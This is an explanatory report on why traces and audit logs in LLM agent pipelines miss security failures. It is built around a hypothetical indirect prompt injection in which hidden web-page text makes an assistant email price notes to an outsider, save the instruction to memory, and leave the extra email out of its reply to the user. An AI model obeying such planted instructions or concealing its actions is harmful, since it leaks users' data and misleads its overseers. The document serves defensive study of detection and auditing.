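# Observability and logging gaps in chained language-model applications, and why they hide security failures

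## How a chained language-model application works and what it records

A chained language-model application, or pipeline, is a program that passes text between one or more language models and other software, such as search tools, databases, memory stores and email services. A language model only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The rest of the pipeline turns that text into searches, messages and changes to files. Coding agents and assistants that read a user's mailbox are examples of pipelines.

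Companies that run pipelines keep records mostly so that engineers can find out why a request failed or took too long. These records are less useful for security. An attacker who can write text that the pipeline will read, such as a web page or an email, can sometimes plant an instruction that the model carries out several steps later. No component returns an error, and the records look like those of any other request.

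### One request, step by step

Suppose a buyer at a company asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and email the summary to a colleague. The assistant consists of a model and a harness, which is the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a harness similarly, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

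The harness starts with retrieval. It fetches the page and strips the HTML down to plain text.

Next it assembles the prompt, a single document containing the operator's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the buyer's message, the text of the page and anything useful from memory. Here the memory store supplies a note from last week on the prices the company pays its other suppliers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Its initial prompt is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight the content should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

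The harness then calls the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run an operation. In this case the model requests the email tool, with the colleague's address and the summary as arguments. The harness, not the model, runs the operation, and the mail service accepts the message. In Codex, the harness then appends the call and its result to the prompt, with an identifier that links the two, and calls the model again. The new prompt begins with the old one, so whatever the web page contributed at the start is still there at each later step. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the prompt grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the conversation so far with a shorter list of items representing it.

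After the email is sent, the harness writes a line about the supplier to the memory store for use in later conversations. In the second model call, the model then writes the final answer, telling the buyer that the colleague has the summary. That answer may not match the actual outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the user the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

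### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside without knowing its inner workings. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share. Logs and metrics provide some of the data for answering those questions. A log is a timestamped message from one component, such as a line recording that the email tool ran at 10:42. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as the share of requests that failed in the past hour. Neither is much help in following a single request. If forty users send email through the assistant in the same minute, a log line may not show whose request it belongs to.

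A trace records one request's path through the pipeline as a set of spans. The first, called the root span, covers the request from start to finish, and each span nested beneath it records one step.

When the buyer's request arrives, the harness generates a trace identifier and passes it to every step, which records it alongside its own span identifier. Searching for the trace identifier then returns a root span with five spans under it: the retrieval, a model call, the email, the memory write and a second model call. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) implements this by wrapping the agent's methods in a few lines of extra code. The wrapper creates the identifiers or passes on existing ones, writes a start event, runs the method, and writes either a completion event with the duration or an error event. A conversation identifier can also link successive requests in the same conversation.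 OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for recording one when it is available.

Content capture means storing the text of prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results in a span, as well as metadata about them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make content capture opt-in because the text is often large and sensitive, costs money to store and may fall under privacy rules. In OpenTelemetry's list of capture settings for its Python code, the default is also to capture no content.

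### The same request with a hidden instruction

Suppose the supplier's page also contains text that a browser does not display, telling AI assistants to send any pricing notes they have to an outside address. The supplier could have added this text, but so could an attacker who broke into the site.

As before, the harness fetches the page, assembles the prompt and calls the model, and the model requests the email to the colleague. When the harness calls the model again with the result, the model requests a second email to the outside address, with the price notes as its body. The mail service accepts this message too, because the assistant's account has permission to send mail. The memory write follows, and the final answer to the buyer mentions only the first email.

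With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the pipeline would leave roughly these entries:

| Step | What the default record contains | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Operation name, identifier of the data source, server address | The buyer asked for this page, and the fetch succeeded |
| Prompt assembly | No span of its own; its size appears as the input token count of the model call | Web pages vary in length, so a few extra sentences do not stand out |
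| Model calls (three) | Model name, token counts, response identifier, reason for stopping | Each call ended in a tool call or a finished answer |
| First email | Tool name, tool description, call identifier | The buyer asked for it |
| Second email | The same fields with a new call identifier | Same tool, no error, no recipient or body on record |
| Memory write | No dedicated operation; at most a general tool or database span | The assistant saves notes after most requests |
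| Final answer | Token count and stop reason of the last model call | The model finished without an error |

The trace has two more spans than the clean run's, one for an extra model call and one for an extra email. An engineer who knew that the buyer wanted only one email might wonder about the second, but the default record leaves out content, including the buyer's message. Many legitimate requests also involve two emails.

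Switching on content capture would add the tool arguments to the record, including the outside address. The hidden sentence from the page might appear only in the captured prompt, because the opt-in field for retrieved documents requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each one. The entry for memory may soon be out of date, since these conventions are still in development. The current text is in a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice.

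Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, hid six instructions in a mock council web page about bin collections. Text extractors ignore a page's styling, so they treat white text on a white background like any other text. Four of the instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, while the extractor dropped one in an HTML comment and another in an image description. This was a small home test, and a model may not follow an instruction that reaches it. But attackers are evidently trying the method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails with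 hidden instructions for AI assistants.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the supplier example. (Egress is network traffic that leaves the system.) The user always asked the agent to summarise a page, which contained an instruction to send private data to an outside server. Over 480 runs, the agent did so with a probability of about 0.89, and checks that looked only at its output missed 95% of the successful attacks. The set-up favoured the attacker because the agent ran on a small open model with a minimal system prompt, and the researchers had placed the sensitive data directly in its context. The 0.89 is therefore a poor guide to commercial assistants, though the harmless-looking final answer does not depend on any of those choices.

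### Why a model follows instructions from a web page

The attack on the supplier page is an indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material the pipeline reads, such as a web page or email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described this kind of attack when most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper demonstrated attacks on real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat, and argued that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions".

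Older software has a version of the same problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets what the user typed as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and the buyer's request and the supplier's page are both text that comes before it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

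Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the prompt in tags that give its role, and by training models to treat tool output as information and never as a command. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as everything else. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of these roles. They trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role it assigned to a piece of text. The training passages were identical except for their tags. When they then wrapped a whole conversation in user tags, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, so style outweighed the tags. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70% where they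 found the most.

So the model may treat a sentence on the supplier's page as a request from the buyer if it sounds like one. How often this happens varies widely. In one test by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on one, very different from the result in *Silent Egress*. Low rates against a fixed set of attacks are only limited reassurance, because Ye and colleagues also cite work in which human attackers who kept adjusting their text succeeded nearly every time.

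Lan and colleagues use the term "context flattening" for the underlying design, in which the harness puts untrusted page text in the same context as the user's request and the operator's instructions. This affects logging as well as defence, because without a separate channel for data, there is no boundary crossing for a log to record.

### Records for debugging and records for security

An audit log records who did what, for security or legal review rather than debugging. It may hold many of the same facts as a trace, but an engineer looking into slow responses can work from a sample of traces, while an investigator needs to find one particular request, possibly months later, and to trust that the log is complete and unaltered.

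Debugging and auditing can call for conflicting design choices. AlSayyad and colleagues intend AgentTrace for security and accountability as well as debugging, and its log files are append-only. They also built it so that a logging failure never blocks the agent. This is sensible for a running service, but it means an auditor may find no log entry for an email the agent sent.

The conflict over content is sharper. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output, along with tool use and calls to other services. OpenTelemetry omits most of that text by default. Both positions are reasonable, because the captured prompt that would expose the hidden instruction also contains the company's price notes, and in other pipelines it would contain customers' medical or financial details. David C also suggests watching for failed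 tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right. That might have caught earlier attempts on the supplier page, but not the run in the table, where every call succeeded.

The mail service probably keeps its own audit log, with the sender, recipient and time of both messages. That log would confirm that the assistant's account wrote to an outside address, but it would not show why.

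### Noticing and reconstructing

The supplier example raises two questions for whoever runs the assistant. The first is whether anyone can notice the failure, which requires a signal that distinguishes this run from ordinary ones, preferably before the second email is sent. The second is whether anyone can reconstruct the failure afterwards by tracing the second email back to the sentence on the page that prompted it.

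A pipeline can detect an attack without recording what caused it. A rule that flags unfamiliar recipients might stop the second email even if the pipeline never logged the web page. The security team would then have the recipient's address but could not tell whether the email resulted from an injection, a mistake by the model or an odd request by the buyer. Fetching the page again might not help, since the attacker may have removed the text. Conversely, a company might record every prompt in full but leave the hidden instruction unnoticed in storage for a year because nobody had a reason to look.

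Reconstructing a run also requires knowing how its events relate to one another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between recording what happened during a run and recording these relationships. The second kind of record, called provenance, shows where a piece of text came from and which later outputs and actions it influenced. The survey models it as a graph. An ordinary trace of the supplier request, even with every word captured, would show the hidden instruction entering the prompt and the second email being sent some seconds later. The investigator would still have to infer that the instruction led to the email.

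## Structural analysis: where the link between an input and an action is lost

Even with a complete trace of the supplier request, an investigator can only infer that the hidden sentence caused the second email. When the model requested that email, its prompt also contained the buyer's message, last week's price notes and the result of the first email, any of which might have caused the request.

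### The execution-provenance graph and its missing edge

Wang and colleagues represent a run as an execution-provenance graph with two main kinds of node. Evidence units are pieces of content, such as the text of a web page, a memory item or the arguments of a tool call. Execution units are events with an actor and a start and end time, such as a retrieval or a tool call. A flat log often puts a tool call and its result in one entry. The graph separates them because the call is an event and the result is content that later steps may use.

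Nine types of edge connect the nodes. They fall into four families according to how someone could find out that an edge exists:

| Edges | What they express | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate, Update | The harness gave this text to a step; a step produced this text; this version replaced that one | Read the harness's log (for Update, only if the memory store keeps versions) |
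| Trigger, Depend-on | Without this, the step would not have happened; without this, its arguments or behaviour would have differed | Rerun with the source removed or changed, or track information flow |
| Derive | This text is a copy, summary or other transformation of that text | Compare the texts, or rely on the agent's own report |
| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | This text justifies a claim or action; these two texts conflict; this text makes something unusable as a justification | Have a person or a model judge the contents |

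Time order is deliberately not an edge, since one step can follow another without depending on it. For the second email, the relevant part of the graph looks like this:

```
fetch the page  (event)
      |
      |  Generate
      v
page text  (content) . . . . . . . .
      ^                            .
      |  Use                       .
      |                            .
second model call  (event)         .  Trigger:
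      |                            .  missing from
      |  Generate                  .  the trace
      v                            .
outside address, body  (content)   .
      ^                            .
      |  Use                       .
      |                            .
second email  (event)  < . . . . . .
```

The second model call also has Use edges, left out of the drawing, to the buyer's message, the price notes and the result of the first email. The harness can log all the solid edges because it assembled the prompt and ran the tool. It cannot log the dotted one, which depends on what the model would have done without the page text. (Trigger edges are loggable in one special case, where the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, such as a retry after an error.)

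With content capture on, an investigator can safely infer a Derive edge from the page to the email's arguments if the outside address appears in the page text and nowhere else in the prompt. But the trace of a legitimate email could contain the same edge, for example if the buyer had asked the assistant to send the supplier some prices using the contact address on its page. The buyer's message would then have triggered the email, and the page would have supplied only the address.

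Influence is also different from support. A text supports an action if its content, taken as given, provides good grounds for the action, whether or not the agent ever read the text. The page text triggered the second email but didn't support it, because a sentence on a supplier's website is not evidence that the buyer wants prices disclosed. Wang and colleagues describe a poisoned memory item the same way, with a Trigger edge but no Support edge. Software that only checks whether an assistant's sources back up its claims would miss this kind of influence, because it discards the causal edges.

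Finer logging does not supply the missing edge either, because a log with one entry per token instead of one per step still describes only the run that took place. Trigger and Depend-on concern what would have happened in a different run. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep logging at the level of steps and put their resources into being able to replay runs. The model's written reasoning is also not a substitute. Wang and colleagues class it as a self-report, because the model may name sources that played no part in its decision or leave out a memory that did.

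### Four stores and eight transfers

The graph describes the record an investigator would want. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) examines where the harness loses the information needed to build that record.

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state among four stores. The working context is the prompt and the KV cache, which holds the inference server's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Session history is the full transcript of one run, kept outside the prompt. Persistent memory lasts from one run to the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages and mailboxes. A state transfer is any movement of information between these stores, and they propose that the harness record each one. The table condenses their list. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text does.

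| Transfer | How it can fail | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a page, file or tool result enters the context | The text contains instructions that the model follows | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly: rules, tool descriptions and memories enter the prompt | A security rule is only advice, with no control enforcing it | Hashes of everything loaded, which control enforces each rule, why each memory was admitted |
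| Compaction: a summary replaces older turns | The summary omits a user's constraint | Constraints and identifiers kept or dropped, pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The entry is unverified or injected | Source passages and their labels, who wrote the entry, result of any check |
| Consolidation: the harness merges memory entries | The merged entry loses its source's limits | Source entries, authority label, entries replaced or revoked |
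| Action | An unauthorised side effect | Tool, arguments, inputs and their labels, approval and how many times it has been used, time |
| Rollback to an earlier state | One store keeps what the others discarded | Matching identifiers for the environment, transcript, memory and cache; effects that cannot be undone |
| Hand-off to a sub-agent | A fault spreads to the next agent | Task, sources, permissions passed on, result returned |

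Shah and Kathrotia sort the failures into three types. The first is admitting unchecked content, as happens when the supplier's hidden sentence enters the prompt.

The second is lossy rewriting. They cite a test suite called ConPACT, on which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who found that consolidation could drop the limits attached to a claim, making it look more authoritative than its source. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

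The third is incomplete restoration. When an agent abandons a line of work, the harness may delete that text from the prompt while the inference server keeps its cached calculations for it. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests by Zhang and Yang in which leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was absent from the request. A log of the full prompt would have omitted the cached data that affected the output. The problem requires a server session that keeps its cache after the agent abandons the work, so it probably does not affect most deployments.

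### An instruction that survives into a later session

An injected instruction may pass through several transfers before it does harm. Shah and Kathrotia work through a five-step chain of this kind, which fits the supplier example with a few changes. Suppose the buyer first tells the assistant never to send prices outside the company. The hidden text contains an instruction to remember that this supplier needs current prices sent to an outside address.

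The harness fetches the page, which is long enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omits the buyer's rule. The harness then records in memory that the supplier needs current prices at that address. A week later, the buyer opens a new session and asks for help with an order. The harness loads this entry into the prompt, and the model emails the prices. When someone notices and restores the workspace, the inference server still holds the session's cache.

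The second session has its own trace identifier, and its trace contains no web page. An engineer who reads every prompt from that session will find the instruction only as a note in the assistant's memory, perhaps in the assistant's own words.

With the proposed records, the engineer could work backwards from the email. The action record lists the email's inputs, including the recalled memory entry. The memory-write record identifies the passages behind that entry, and the observation record gives their source as the supplier's page. The compaction record shows that the buyer's rule was lost during compaction. This works only if the company still has the earlier transcript. Shah and Kathrotia say the company must keep any turn that fed a memory entry for as long as the entry exists, which could mean keeping some conversations for years.

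At least part of this chain works in practice. Shah and Kathrotia cite Zou and colleagues, who planted instructions on a single product page. A web agent saved them to memory and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. No benchmark yet covers the whole chain, from the injection to the incomplete rollback.

### The test on 240 trajectories

To test their record format, Shah and Kathrotia wrote a Python harness that covers all eight transfers and ran 240 multi-step trajectories through it. Half were benign. The other 120 contained injected faults from six families, with 20 runs per family: observations with forged source information, constraints lost in compaction, memory entries that gained authority in consolidation, approvals reused after a rollback, caches left in place after a rollback, and sub-agents that broke permission or data-flow rules.

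| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Benign runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle spans in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle spans held no lasting record of approvals, so privileged actions that a user had approved triggered false alarms. The tool log missed faults that occurred between tool calls. The checks that needed no model missed only constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrase.

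These figures are better evidence about the record format than about real attacks. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults, which correspond closely to fields that their format has and the others lack. A log of tool calls, for example, could hardly reveal a stale cache. Shah and Kathrotia also acknowledge that the design still needs testing on live workloads.

The comparison of versions with fields removed is more informative. Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its sources reduced the share of faulty runs traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing approvals and cache identifiers instead reduced it to 65.0%, and removing the before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text reduced it to 83.3%. The links between texts therefore contributed the most, and a list of spans usually lacks them.

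The harness can record which passages it put in the prompt, which provides what Wang and colleagues call Use edges. These links may be enough when only one passage is untrusted. But if an assistant reads forty web pages before sending an email, the record will link the email to all forty without showing which ones influenced it.

The overhead was small. Over 20,000 calls, seven of the eight transfers took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record, and the eighth, compaction, took 81.6. Records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand transfers. These figures exclude the full transcripts, which the harness stores separately, and the checks that each require a model call.

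### One user's authority across several logs

In the examples so far, a single harness ran every step. A company's assistant may also use a document store, a chat service and an issue tracker, each with its own audit log, and it may pass work to sub-agents that run elsewhere. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) ask whether an investigator could find everything an agent did under one delegation, their term for a grant of authority from a user. A delegation can outlast any single trace, and two delegations to the same agent can overlap.

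One of their examples has five events, all from the same user and agent within a short period. The agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each event has a different trace identifier. Grouping the events by time gives one task, by tool gives two, and by trace gives five, and the logs are consistent with all three groupings.

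If a log has at least two events and no field that depends on the delegation, its events can be divided between two delegations in different ways without changing the log. Nobody can therefore recover the true division from the log alone. The paper's first illustration, which has six events, does not demonstrate this, because grouping them by trace and grouping them by tool give the same result. The general result is close to true by definition, and it does not show how well an investigator could guess the division.

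Mishra and Sharad's simulations suggest that inferring from traces which events belong to a delegation can be unreliable. When an agent read from several systems in parallel, grouping by trace identifier recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events. With many retries, the median was 4%. This method worked well where several agents happened to share one connected trace. Grouping by time window usually recovered all the events, but often mixed in events from other delegations that used the same tools.

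Sub-agents often start their own sessions and retries create more, so a shared session identifier is not enough to trace an action to its input. A flat identifier also does not show which session started which. Mishra and Sharad instead route tool calls through a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each event, tied to an authenticated user and linked to any parent delegation. In a small deployment, this added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The gateway cannot record calls that bypass it.

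This would show on whose behalf the assistant acted, but not why. Both emails in the supplier example would carry the buyer's delegation identifier, and Mishra and Sharad say that their records cannot distinguish an injected action from an intended one. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore keep two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where content came from and where it can flow. A mailbox belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to read it and its messages may contain an attacker's instructions. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system has to check both graphs when deciding whether to allow a tool call.

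### Why a rerun may not repeat the fault

The Trigger edge depends on what would have happened without the hidden sentence, so an investigator might delete the sentence and run the request again. But the outcome may change even if the investigator changes nothing. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons: model inference is not exactly repeatable, tools read outside data that may have changed, and retries and routing decisions alter how many times a step runs.

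The first reason applies even when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses among likely tokens, is zero. Computers round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests are processed together. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the output of hosted models therefore varies at any temperature. A single changed token can lead to a different tool call. But a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly, so shared hosting, rather than language models themselves, causes much of this variation.

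Rerunning an agent's code can give different results even when no model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agent's unchanged code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. Only 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random seed before every step raised the number of matches to 68.

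Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 runs, the first difference was in text about when a login token expired, and 24 of these still reached the same final database state and test results. A more worrying case was a run that Liu and Lu reconstructed in two ways, both of which passed every check. When they sent both versions the same password-reset request, the responses matched, but the databases ended up with different contents because the random number generators were in different positions. The printed record did not show this. All of these results come from one old version of AppWorld, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

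Recording can solve part of the problem. Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, saves the input and output of every marked model call, tool call and routing decision, and can play them back without calling the model. Recording took a median of 23 microseconds per event, and 20 replays were identical. The test covered only six small incidents with simulated models, so it shows that playback works but gives little evidence of how completely Chronicle would capture a live agent.

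Playback reproduces what happened. It cannot show what the model would have done without the hidden sentence, because the recording contains no answer to that prompt. Someone has to call the model again, and the variation returns. The investigator is then estimating a difference between two probabilities:

*effect of the sentence = P(second email | page as fetched) − P(second email | sentence removed)*

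In a hypothetical test, if the model sent the second email in 12 of 20 reruns with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence would almost certainly be a cause. If it sent the email in 3 reruns with the sentence and 1 without it, it would be hard to tell. Identifying the cause of an attack that succeeds only occasionally will therefore take many reruns.

Finding the responsible step is harder still. Jaineet Shah argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. Rerunning an early step also means making every later random choice again, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by a statistically clear margin.

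### What instrumentation could close

Much of the missing information already passes through the harness, so its developers could start recording it now. This includes the sources of each memory entry, the text before and after compaction, approvals, random seeds and the exact output of each model call. Some checks on these records are harder, such as deciding whether a paraphrased summary still contains the buyer's rule. That requires a model, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model reading untrusted text for this purpose can itself be compromised by a prompt injection.

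Closing other gaps requires cooperation from outside. A delegation identifier is useful only if calls to every relevant system carry it. Commercial model providers often hide the state of their caches, so the harness can record only that the state is unknown. Providers could also make inference more repeatable, though that would not show which part of a prompt mattered.

That last gap comes from the model itself, because its output does not identify which part of the prompt it acted on. A more detailed log of the same run would not close the gap, but replay can estimate which part it was. Developers can also design the pipeline so that untrusted text cannot affect certain actions, for example by attaching information-flow labels to the text.

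Existing systems are still some way from closing even the part of the gap that instrumentation could close. Wang and colleagues report three shortcomings in the work they surveyed. Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use for it, such as debugging, enforcement and recovery. None of the 25 benchmarks they catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence through tools and memory to actions and recovery. The systems they reviewed also do not report protecting their traces against later alteration.

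The survey followed citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed some systems. Shah and Kathrotia cite two, Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS, that do chain records with hashes so that later edits can be detected, though both focus on tool calls. Their own design also uses hash chains, but they assume that nobody has compromised the harness that writes the records.

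## Formal argument: what a log can prove when the audited party wrote it

The harness writes most of the records described so far, so a company will often back a promise about its agent with a log from its own software. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows that such a log can never establish, on its own, that the agent always followed a rule, even if the company signs every entry.

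### From a statement to an auditable claim

Their example is a firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails some of them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor could not check this claim because it does not specify what period it covers, what counts as approval or which records would show whether it is true.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed (which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers), and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "our agent is safe" specifies none of these. They adapted this definition from an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, under which a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable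 before accepting the work.

The firm's statement becomes the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. The claim is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments.

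The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant email and that each email met P-7. It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one email broke P-7. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Two histories, one log

The formal model divides the writers of records into two groups. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes the agent's log. It may leave actions out, but it never logs an action the agent did not take. The independent writers, here the mail gateway and the authorisation server, belong to other teams. They accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. Under the model's assumptions, any approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner.

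A decision rule is sound if it is never wrong, meaning that it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. (A rule that always returned "undecidable" would be sound but useless.)

Now suppose the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants. In a second possible history, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of its log:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
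|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Grants issued | a, b | a, b |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |

A rule that reads only the agent's log gets the same input in both histories, so it must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not. So the only sound verdict is "undecidable", which is the paper's central lemma.

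The lemma is nearly obvious, but it gives auditors a useful test, which is to ask whether any record would look different if there had been a violation. Janssen (2026) made a similar argument a few months earlier in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. In one example, one agent reads confidential deal documents and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, and a plain log of them looks the same whether or not information passed between the agents.

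The missing Trigger edge in the supplier example is a similar problem, because the trace could look the same whether or not the hidden sentence caused the second email.

### Three conditions for support

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from the lemma.

The first is coverage by an independent record. Suppose the agent could always have sent one more email without a grant and left no trace in any independent record. Then every history in which the claim is true has a counterpart with the same records in which the claim is false, so no sound rule can return "supported". Financial auditors address this problem by starting from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and checking that each item appears in the company's books. For the email agent, the outside source is the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through. Comparing the logs in both directions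 also reveals entries in the agent's log that have no matching delivery.

The second condition applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action together with its arguments, such as an email's recipient. An independent record must then show that approval, including the arguments. If the approval appears only in the agent's log, or the independent record omits the recipient, the same records could exist even if nobody approved sending that email to that address. This affects a common design in which the harness displays "Send this email?" and logs the click. The proof relies on the possibility that the agent's log shows an approval nobody gave, which the model allows because it bans invented entries for actions but not for approvals.

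*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact content of the authorised request. The record would establish which arguments were authorised, although the current implementation leaves the field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts empty. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend asking people to approve every email separately, because they may start approving without reading. A grant for a defined batch can still be checked, but no grant shows what the approver understood.

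The third condition is that auditors check completeness separately from integrity. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. A signature shows who vouched for the entries. But if the agent sends email c and never logs it, the chain and signatures are the same as if it had never sent c. Having an outside party hold copies of the chain's hashes doesn't reveal the omission, because those hashes cover only the entries the agent submitted. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify 28 logs, and its hash chain verified on all of them.

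In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) uses the result to distinguish a decision record's form from its truth. Software can check whether the record has the required form, but no check on the record alone can establish that it is true.

### The March claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the March claim in five situations, which they call states. They wrote the records as teaching examples and did not run an agent.

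| State | Evidence | Verdict | What settles or blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Configuration only: the agent may email any domain, and an approval step is set up | Claim undecidable | A configuration contains no record of emails sent |
| B | Email tx-19: the agent's, server's and gateway's logs agree on recipient and attachment | This email met P-7 | The claim still needs every other March delivery matched to a grant |
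| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the chat interface, a delivery in the gateway's log, no grant in a complete server log | Claim contradicted | P-7 requires a grant, and a confirmation is not one |
| D | Email tx-31: the agent's entry names no grant and has no correlation identifier; the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | The missing hour might contain the grant |
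| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails; the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email | Nothing shows who used the account |

For tx-19, the server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching attachment hash. The finding therefore rests on records from three separate writers. The verdict on tx-23 establishes only that the email lacked a grant; the user who clicked to confirm may well have wanted to send it.

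No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but one may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. If the lost hour had come before the agent sent tx-23, the missing records might have contained the grant for that email, and the verdict on tx-23 would be undecidable too.

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness did not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid signature does not show which of these happened. A client identifier in the gateway's log could show which program sent the email. If the agent sent it and the server's log was complete, the missing grant would contradict the claim.

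### Why one exception is enough

The March claim covers every relevant email, so a single violation refutes it. The gateway's log and the agent's own entry show that the agent sent the email in tx-23, and a complete grant log would contain any grant that covered it. The claim is therefore false in every history consistent with those records, even if other records are missing.

Refuting a claim can still require one log to be complete. The violation here is a missing grant, and only a complete grant log can show that a grant is missing. If P-7 had banned emails to a particular address, an authenticated record of one such email would have been enough.

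The claim is much harder to support. If the agent could send email without going through the gateway, the claim would remain undecidable even after an auditor matched a thousand deliveries to a thousand grants.

This asymmetry helps anyone investigating an attack. If the company in the supplier example claimed that the buyer approved every outside email, the mail service's log and a complete record of approvals would be enough to refute the claim, even if nobody knew about the hidden sentence.

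The standard of proof is also stricter than the one auditors usually apply. A sound rule must never be wrong, whereas auditors often work from samples and tolerate small errors. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave sampling out. An "undecidable" verdict therefore means the records do not settle the claim with certainty, though they may still be good evidence for it.

### If the assumptions fail

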